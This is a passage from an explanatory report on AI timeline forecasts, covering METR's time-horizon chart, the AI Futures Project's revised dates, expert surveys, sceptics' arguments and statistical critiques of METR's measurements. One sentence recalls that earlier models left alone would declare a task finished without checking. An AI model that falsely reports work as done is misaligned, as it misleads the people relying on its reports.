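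Around the start of 2026, the model gave later dates than the scenario. Newspapers reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in "AI 2027". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage had misunderstood them. They wrote that their medians, the dates by which they gave each milestone a 50% chance of having happened, had moved gradually.

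The medians soon moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder forward by more than a year, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports a similar change for Lifland. This was partly because new data from METR led the project to shorten its doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. But the project also changed its judgement about what is enough, cutting the 80 per cent horizon it required from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months.

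| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before the November revision | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The later forecasts use a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. An AI reaches it when a company would rather rely on that AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

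By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had lost some confidence in the chart. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) names two "huge weaknesses" of their original method: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the growth will be. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the doubling of uplift minus 1. For example, uplift might go from 1.25 to 1.5, then to 2, 3 and 5. They came to prefer the uplift method. It avoids both problems with time horizons, but it depends on knowing how much AI helps, which engineers may misjudge.

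### The November revision

The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They place that acceleration five months ahead of "AI 2027".

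They reached their dates in several ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending people's own reports of how much AI increases their output | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
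| Tom Davidson's simple model of a runaway driven by software alone | some time in 2027 |
| The project's own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods starts from a required time horizon, so the best-known forecast associated with METR's chart no longer depends directly on the calculation that made the chart famous.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they extrapolate from much the same information, namely METR's estimate and what AI companies and their staff report about themselves. If that information is wrong, most of the dates are wrong too. METR estimated Anthropic's overall speed-up at a factor of about two, but said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

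The February date is the hardest to trust. Three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the project's model had given a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong but have not worked out why. The February forecast comes from the few runs of that same model that happened to match the new estimate. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. They say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

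Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change in forecasts is in the right direction but has gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. An independent study is better evidence than a company's word, so updating on it was reasonable. But some of the sudden change may reflect when forecasters paid attention, and not only what happened in November.

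### The chart's reach

The chart has spread beyond forecasters. Marcus wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that by spring 2025 it had appeared in the *Financial Times*, and that people on social media were using it to predict that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks longer than an hour. He praised the technical paper but criticized METR for dropping its careful qualifications in blog posts and tweets. The prediction proved wrong for messy work, since agents at OpenAI still failed at most of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026.

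In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* described days when the whole technology world seemed to be waiting for the chart's next update. The Indian Express repeats a joke that the chart is holding up the global stock market, and says this may be only a slight exaggeration. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that a Google DeepMind engineer wrote that METR's work first introduced many people to the case that AI will be a big deal. Witkin himself thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

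People who repeat the chart often change its meaning. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, a newsletter for investors, says that METR measures how long AI can keep working before it makes mistakes, and that an hour will become a day and then a week. The METR author lists this reading of the measure among the common errors. A model rated at one hour fails half of its hour-long tasks, but an investor who believed the newsletter would expect it to work for an hour without mistakes.

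Academics have been more careful. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) use a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 to ask whether companies will soon write software they now buy. They call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do. They also found mixed market evidence, with purchased software gaining a larger share of US investment.

Sequoia's essay "2026: This is AGI" uses the chart to argue that "AGI is here, now". The chart alone cannot support this claim. Extrapolating the trend gives a future date on which AI will reach some required horizon. If AI has already reached that horizon, the argument no longer needs the trend and depends entirely on why that horizon should count as AGI.

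### How the forecasts have fared

Horizons have grown faster than the original trend of doubling every seven months predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about six hours when Astra came out eighteen months later, but the reported figure is nearly seven times that. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) gives METR's projection from spring 2025, that the horizon would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. At the recent rate, it would do so around April 2027.

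The same news report said that horizons had doubled every three months during 2024. Extending this shorter trend would have given 64 hours by September 2026, much closer to the reported 40. But it was based on few models, and it was reasonable in 2025 to think that it might be a temporary burst.

Even people close to the data underestimated the change. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made her forecast for 2026 in January, when the best horizon was about five hours, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The old trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too cautious. If Astra's reported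 horizon is right, it reached the top of her range almost four months before the end of the year.

Other forecasters overestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls fairly good arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning. GPT-5's measured horizon on METR's tasks at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated that progress that year was about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, well short of the jump he had thought possible.

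"AI 2027" also predicted faster early progress than occurred. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader pointed out that the scenario's superexponential line reached an 80 per cent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, about three doublings short. Another reader noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by the end of August 2025. The best score had risen from about 64 per cent to 75 per cent since the scenario appeared, roughly half the predicted gain.

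In January 2026, Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, judged it somewhat too fast about progress in general. In November, its authors judged it five months too slow about how much AI speeds up AI research. A scenario can be too optimistic about benchmark scores and too cautious about AI's effect on research, so the earlier misses still count.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real tasks than METR's chart or "AI 2027" would suggest, and that the gap is growing. He finds that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either predicts.

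OpenAI's published success rates support part of this. The 50 per cent horizon they imply doubled about every five months and reached a little over two hours in October. A one-year horizon is almost ten doublings beyond that. At the five-month rate, those doublings would take about four years, until near the end of 2030. They would take about three years if these tasks now followed METR's recent trend.

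If AI improved at real work as fast as it does on METR's tasks, a lower starting point would delay the forecast by a fixed amount, about 15 months in this case. Slower growth is a more serious problem because the delay gets longer with every doubling. OpenAI's figures suggest slower growth, but they cover only seven months at one company.

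## The case that AGI is still years away

Slower growth in the time horizon would delay AGI, but some researchers expect a long wait even if the horizon keeps doubling quickly. They think human-level intelligence needs abilities that METR's tasks don't test and that AI won't pick up by getting better at code. They most often cite learning continually from experience, being right almost every time, and understanding how the physical world behaves.

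### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has argued since mid-2025 that models are less useful than they look because they don't learn as they work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up his transcripts and pick out good clips. These short text tasks ought to suit a language model. A human assistant might also do them badly in the first week, but would gradually learn what Patel likes. A model starts each job with the same weights, and written instructions can pass on only what the employer can put into words.

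In METR's original paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to complete tasks that the staff had done in the course of their work. The contractors were highly skilled, so they were slower mostly because they didn't know the project. An AI that gets better at coding still lacks this knowledge, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design.

Models also need far more examples than people do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that code is the easy case because a company can have a model produce huge numbers of answers, keep those that pass an automatic check, and train the next model on them. But a manager who learns each quarter whether a decision worked gets only four examples a year. According to the article, AI will probably need new methods to learn from so few examples.

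Patel once gave a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. By November 2026 he was predicting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, as The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* reports. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. He has changed his mind about how AI will get the missing abilities. AI research has many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He thinks AI that is good at improving those measures will find better ways of learning, and will make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

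If Patel is right, coding skill only has to help somebody invent continual learning, not turn into it. One critic replied to him on X that choosing a measure that captures general intelligence is most of the work. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That would test fast learning, but not whether the model remembers anything six months later.

### Reliability

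Marcus considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, so he objects to METR's use of a 50 per cent success rate. More practice at coding may not make AI more reliable in other work, because coding mistakes are unusually easy to catch and correct. When a program fails a test, the agent sees the failure and tries again. A contract with a bad clause produces no error message, so an agent could become excellent at fixing mistakes that tests reveal without getting better at noticing other mistakes.

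Andrej Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla, said in October 2025 that AI agents "just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that by December agents were doing about 80 per cent of his coding, up from 20 per cent in November. But he warned that they built on wrong assumptions without checking them and didn't ask for clarification when confused. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that in February 2026 he said they still needed people for direction, judgement and taste.

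Karpathy went further in October 2026. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*, he wrote that the most advanced agents can finish in weeks what used to take experienced professionals years. He added that a small group feel "the curve going vertical", while most professionals see only a modest benefit. He has reversed his view of coding agents, mostly before the autumn, but here he was describing who benefits from AI, not forecasting AGI. His account also suggests that some sceptics and enthusiasts disagree because they have used different systems.

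Marcus has changed his view of what AI can do but not of how close AGI is. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on the day of the model's release that it looked impressive. He was delighted that in ARC-AGI-3 it built symbolic world models (explicit descriptions of how each game works), an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. He called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks he had proposed with Miles Brundage.

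In an interview published on 7 November, he said that AI companies had given up relying on larger language models alone and now surrounded them with conventional programs. He calls this neurosymbolic AI and says the companies won't admit to using it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) adds evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose harness the company accidentally published in March. The harness has more than 500,000 lines, and researchers estimated that 98.4 per cent are infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model makes a request and the program carries it out. The article's author, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose its way or declare a task finished without checking.

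The number of lines doesn't show how much the harness contributes, since a long program can manage permissions and files while the model solves the problem. If Marcus is still right about the cause of recent progress, that partly weakens the case for a long wait, because he used to say companies were neglecting the method they needed and now says they all use it. His remaining argument is that conventional programs help most in coding and mathematics, where they can check the answers, and may help much less elsewhere.

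### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that large language models can never reach human-level intelligence. He agrees that they are getting very good at writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He argues that a system must predict the consequences of its actions to act sensibly, which requires a world model, an internal simulation of how things change. Language models generate text well because words are discrete, so a model can give each possible next word a probability. LeCun says the generative approach fails on video, which is continuous and full of unpredictable detail. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes his February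 2026 complaint that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

He supports this with a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, set out on 30 November. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of about three bytes each, or up to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some two megabytes a second arriving through the optic nerve:

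16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

By LeCun's calculation, a small child has taken in about as much data by sight as the largest models get from text. This doesn't show that intelligence requires that much data, because much of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a second earlier, and people who are blind from birth grow up to be just as intelligent. LeCun also says that people upload this much video to YouTube every half hour, so the obstacle must be that current methods learn too little from the video available.

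Astra's success at planning its moves in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against LeCun's broader claim that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions. But the benchmark's games are discrete and fully predictable, so they don't test his narrower claim about continuous, noisy data. How much the narrower claim matters depends on the definition of AGI. It is decisive if AGI must be able to cook or repair a roof, but an AI accountant might not need an intuitive grasp of how a cup falls.

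According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun repeated his comparison between text and a child's vision in February and called language models a dead end again in July. He also has a commercial interest in this view, since his new company has raised $1.03 billion to build world models.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects a long wait but is much more optimistic about robots. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that his median date for full automation is 2040. But he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about whether better AI can speed up AI research enormously without more computing power or outside data. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years, while Kokotajlo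 thinks it is more likely than not.

### Newman's reading of the METR paper

When METR's chart first appeared, it was evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts, according to the blogger Steve Newman. The original paper projected that within about five years, AI would complete half of month-long software tasks. Newman reasoned in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that if even this took five years, AI that could replace most workers should take longer. He thought the paper was otherwise little help in predicting AGI, though many readers in spring 2025 took it to mean that AGI would arrive within five years.

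To estimate how much longer it would take, he corrected the time horizon in two ways. Requiring AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 50 made the horizon about five times shorter, and comparing AI with people who already knew the project, instead of newcomers, made it about ten times shorter. Together these corrections shorten the horizon by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, which take 40 months at seven months each. He then added time for messy work and for fields other than software, and estimated that AI that is fully human-level at a broad range of tasks is ten years or more away.

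Later data have undermined Newman's timing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle one-hour tasks in February 2025. If that length had kept doubling every seven months, AI would have reached tasks that take a working month in mid-2029, but at the recent rate it would get there around April 2027. Newman's 40 months of corrections also shrink to about 20. Together these changes move his earliest date forward by almost four years, from 2035 to about 2031. Readers also told him that a factor of ten was too large for month-long tasks, because newcomers spend a smaller share of a long project learning the background.

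Newman had partly allowed for this. OpenAI's o3 had just scored above the trend when he wrote, and he noted that faster growth could bring a one-month horizon by 2027. His point about the kind of task has held up better. METR gave its tasks an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16 and estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Newman would have predicted the much shorter horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks.

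### What surveys of experts report

The largest differences between published dates come partly from differences in the survey questions. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed at least 264 experts and superforecasters (people with very accurate forecasting records) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts included AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers.

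The survey's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80 per cent in both groups. It also asked them to assume that this will happen and forecast the year. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

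Because 2050 is a conditional median, it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. For an expert who gave the median answer to every question, the overall chance is 80 per cent of the conditional one:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

This expert's overall chance reaches 50 per cent only some time between 2050 and 2065.

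None of this contradicts Chen and his colleagues' claim that AGI already exists. A system could match an educated adult at almost every cognitive task and still fall short of the best tenth of tax lawyers. Even an AI that outperformed all of them would not meet the survey's definition if it cost six times as much as they do, or if its maker kept it for internal use. The survey does conflict with the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35 to 65 per cent chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028, because the two milestones are similar.

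Other forecasts give earlier dates. The median answer AI researchers gave AI Impacts in December 2024 was 2042. In late July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. They expected "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, in August 2028, so the change of definition moved their date by about four years. All these answers predate Astra. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

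### The experts' record on benchmarks

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on the report points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump is smaller than the percentages suggest.

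The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has recorded similar errors on other tests. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6 per cent. AI did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Ramez Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, concedes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that forecasters have repeatedly made this mistake and that he could be making it too.

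The survey that produced the 2050 date seems to contain the same error. Its median expert expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. If Astra's 80 per cent horizon is five to eleven times shorter than its reported 40 hours, it is already about 3.5 to 8 hours.

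This record is a good reason to think the panel's AGI dates are too late, because nearly all the errors are in that direction, but it doesn't show how late. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and written questions, where AI has improved fastest, while the survey's definition requires success in every desk occupation. The date therefore depends on the job AI masters last, and forecasters could have predicted success on olympiad problems far too late and still be right about that job.

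## Whether the measurements are good enough for the forecasts

Experts' poor record of predicting benchmark results is a reason to expect AGI sooner only if benchmarks measure progress properly. Critics of METR's chart object to how few long tasks it includes, how METR timed people, which curve METR fits, and how METR treats failures and cheating. The errors that harm a forecast most are those that overstate only the newest models' time horizons, because they make the trend line too steep. The further that line is extended, the less accurate the forecast becomes.

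### Too few long tasks

TH1 had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours, although the best models had horizons in that range for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on the one-to-two-hour tasks but never solved any of the six two-to-four-hour tasks. Its horizon came out at about an hour because those failures lowered the curve. If it had solved one or two of the six, METR would have reported a longer horizon.

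TH1.1 had more long tasks, but the best models soon outgrew it too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Alexander Barry of METR showed that the estimate depended on a small number of tasks. Without the 34 tasks that METR has published, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and nearly all of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of task, so the successes were probably genuine, but they had a large effect on a figure that is supposed to describe software work as a whole.

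Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the original paper's main authors, accepts that single results are imprecise. In a list of the method's limitations, he writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also thinks there is little sense in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent better than the last one. Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the individual estimates, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon.

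Kwa defends the trend on the grounds that it covers a huge range of task lengths. From GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years, or once every 5.8 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was only six hours, the doubling time rises only slightly, to 6.3 months. But the same error would mean that Opus 4.6 made no gain over GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier with a horizon of about six hours. An early version of METR's chart shows how imprecise a forecast from a short trend can be. It used only the longer tasks and some models released within six months of one another, and its interval for the longest horizon a year later ran from 30 minutes to two years.

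The TH2 tasks that METR added in November 2026 partly fix this problem. METR again has tasks that the best models fail, so it can look for the upper limit of what they can do. But Newsroom America reports that the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so the tasks reduce one uncertainty but add another. Kinniment and colleagues write in their paper's title that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

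### How METR timed people

Witkin objects most strongly to METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. Most of METR's tasks that take longer than a minute come from a collection called HCAST. METR recruited 140 people to attempt these tasks, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Most had at least three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The original chart used 286 of their successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people, all from one network, to software engineers as a whole. He adds that METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

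The bonuses weaken the second complaint. Anyone who completed a task earned a bonus of half their hourly rate for each hour the task took people on average, and the fastest person also earned a bonus at the full rate. Someone on $80 an hour who completed a task that took four hours on average would earn an extra $160, plus another $320 if they were the fastest. If they wasted an hour, they would earn $80 more but could lose the $320 bonus.

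Other features of the method make the times too short. The blog post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could drop a task that was going badly and mostly had to stop after eight hours. METR averaged only the successful attempts, so the hardest tasks probably take longer than their listed times. Kwa agrees that the estimates would rise if a failed eight-hour attempt counted as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. METR left such attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Kwa thinks that reasonable conventions for handling the times could change the horizons by more than a quarter. But the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than the people METR timed.

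Witkin's first complaint is right if the goal is to learn how long an ordinary programmer would take. The choice of people matters a great deal, since METR found that outside contractors took much longer than its own staff on the staff's code. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale writes in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* that the models' results on that code fitted the main chart only when METR compared them with the contractors. But to measure a rate of growth, METR needs a consistent standard more than a representative one, because timing slower people throughout would not change the doubling time.

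The estimated times are a bigger problem because they are concentrated among the long tasks. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, report that METR used an expert's figure instead of a measured time for 29 per cent of the TH1.1 tasks, including most of those of eight hours or more. The HCAST contributor distrusts these figures in particular. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours, though the contributor says that they were honest.

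METR's Barry estimated how large these errors are by comparing repeated timings of the same tasks. About 80 per cent of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. Even if the errors are random, the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated, so the measured horizon of a model that solves them is too long.

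To estimate the effect, Barry added further random errors to the task lengths, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to a data set with no errors. This suggests that the true 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 was 25 to 40 per cent shorter than reported, though he can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Models before Opus 4.5 were hardly affected. The correction therefore lowers the estimate of recent growth, a problem Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out. On the reported figures, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. With Barry's corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, it doubled every 4.0 months. That is still much faster than the original doubling time of seven months, but the exact rate since 2024 is uncertain.

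### The choice of curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. Its program scored each possible curve by how well it matched a model's results, minus a penalty for steepness. Such a penalty, called regularization, can stop a program from fitting random noise, but here it made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50 per cent horizons of the strongest models by up to 20 per cent and lowered those of the weakest, which made the trend slightly too steep.

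Even without the penalty, METR's curve responds too strongly to failures on very easy tasks. For a strong model, it predicts almost certain success on a task that takes a person a minute. If the model fails one or two such tasks, the fit can accommodate those failures only by flattening the whole curve. Barry demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

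Barry then tried several reasonable alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. These alternatives lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions for tasks left out of the fitting. Nearly all the resulting horizon estimates were within METR's published intervals. The choice of curve can easily decide which of two similar models looks better, but it is a smaller source of error than the choice of tasks.

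### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Marcus and his co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, say the chart rests on a flawed premise, that a problem's difficulty can be rated by how long people need for it. For example, METR recorded 23 hours 37 minutes for writing a payment-processing program. A task can take people a long time because it is tedious, which is no obstacle for a machine.

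This relationship can be tested, and Nguyen and Fithian did so in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In their analysis, the probability p that a model completes a task follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

Here t is the human time, α is the model's ability and β is a slope shared by all the models. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR assumes f is a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian estimate its shape from the data and require only that it never falls as tasks get longer.

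Their second statistical model also gives each task a difficulty of its own:

θ = f(log₂ t) + (an effect shared by similar tasks) + (an effect specific to the task).

The statistical model allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty, as real tasks do. It also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task tending to have the same result. If the attempts were independent, an AI model would have succeeded every time or failed every time on about 60 per cent of the tasks it tried, but the actual share was 83 per cent. Running an AI model eight times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it on eight different tasks, and a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

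Both new statistical models predicted results on unseen tasks better than the best of METR's versions, on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall, which answers much of Marcus and Davis's objection for this set of tasks. But f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so difficulty barely rises with human time in that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

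The upward trend remains in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. The fitting method does not build in that growth, because it does not use release dates to estimate the horizons. Most of their corrections affect GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. When they plotted the models' abilities (α) directly and rescaled them, the points almost matched METR's chart.

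Their result is less reassuring about the future. Forecasters who extrapolate to a horizon of a working year have to assume that f stays straight well beyond the 30-hour limit of the TH1.1 tasks. It could instead flatten again, and models would then pass quickly from week-long tasks to month-long ones, or it could become steeper and hold them up for years. Other sets of software tasks may not show the same relationship. The price of a freelance programming job should roughly reflect the hours involved, but METR's Kwa notes that price had no correlation with a model's success on one set of these jobs, and he still doesn't know why.

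### Whether growth is levelling off

A quantity that grows towards a ceiling can look exponential at first. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit this pattern just as well as they fit an exponential. They fitted an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up until an inflection point and then slows, to the data for the 15 models that had been the best of their time up to November 2025. METR had reported that an S-curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

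Their curve matched the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They admit the comparison is unfair. They measured errors in minutes, so a 20-minute error on a recent model counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the times, so errors of the same proportion count equally.

The simple curve is wrong, because later models have exceeded its ceiling. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. The best horizon then was between one and a half and two hours, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Opus 4.6 exceeded that in the month the paper came out, even at the bottom of its wide interval.

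Ge and colleagues proposed a second, better-argued model. They treat a horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They prove that the product of several such curves, starting one after another, can look exponential until the last one passes its inflection point. They estimate that the inflection point is November 2024 for basic training and June 2026 for reasoning. The model predicts slower progress than METR's trend from about July 2026, unless someone makes another advance as important as reasoning.

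This forecast has not done well so far either. On METR's original trend, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by July 2026, when the two forecasts separate. The reasoning curve was near its halfway point by then and could only about double, so the forecast allows a horizon of roughly 14 hours at most. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours is nearly three times that. Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index also show no slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

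Ge and colleagues said they were offering a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and their general point still holds. Past data cannot show when an exponential trend will end, because an exponential curve and one that later slows are nearly identical until the slowdown starts. If the speed-up since 2024 came mainly from reasoning, whether it continues depends on how much more companies can gain from that method and whether they find another.

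### Success rates of 50, 80 and 99 per cent

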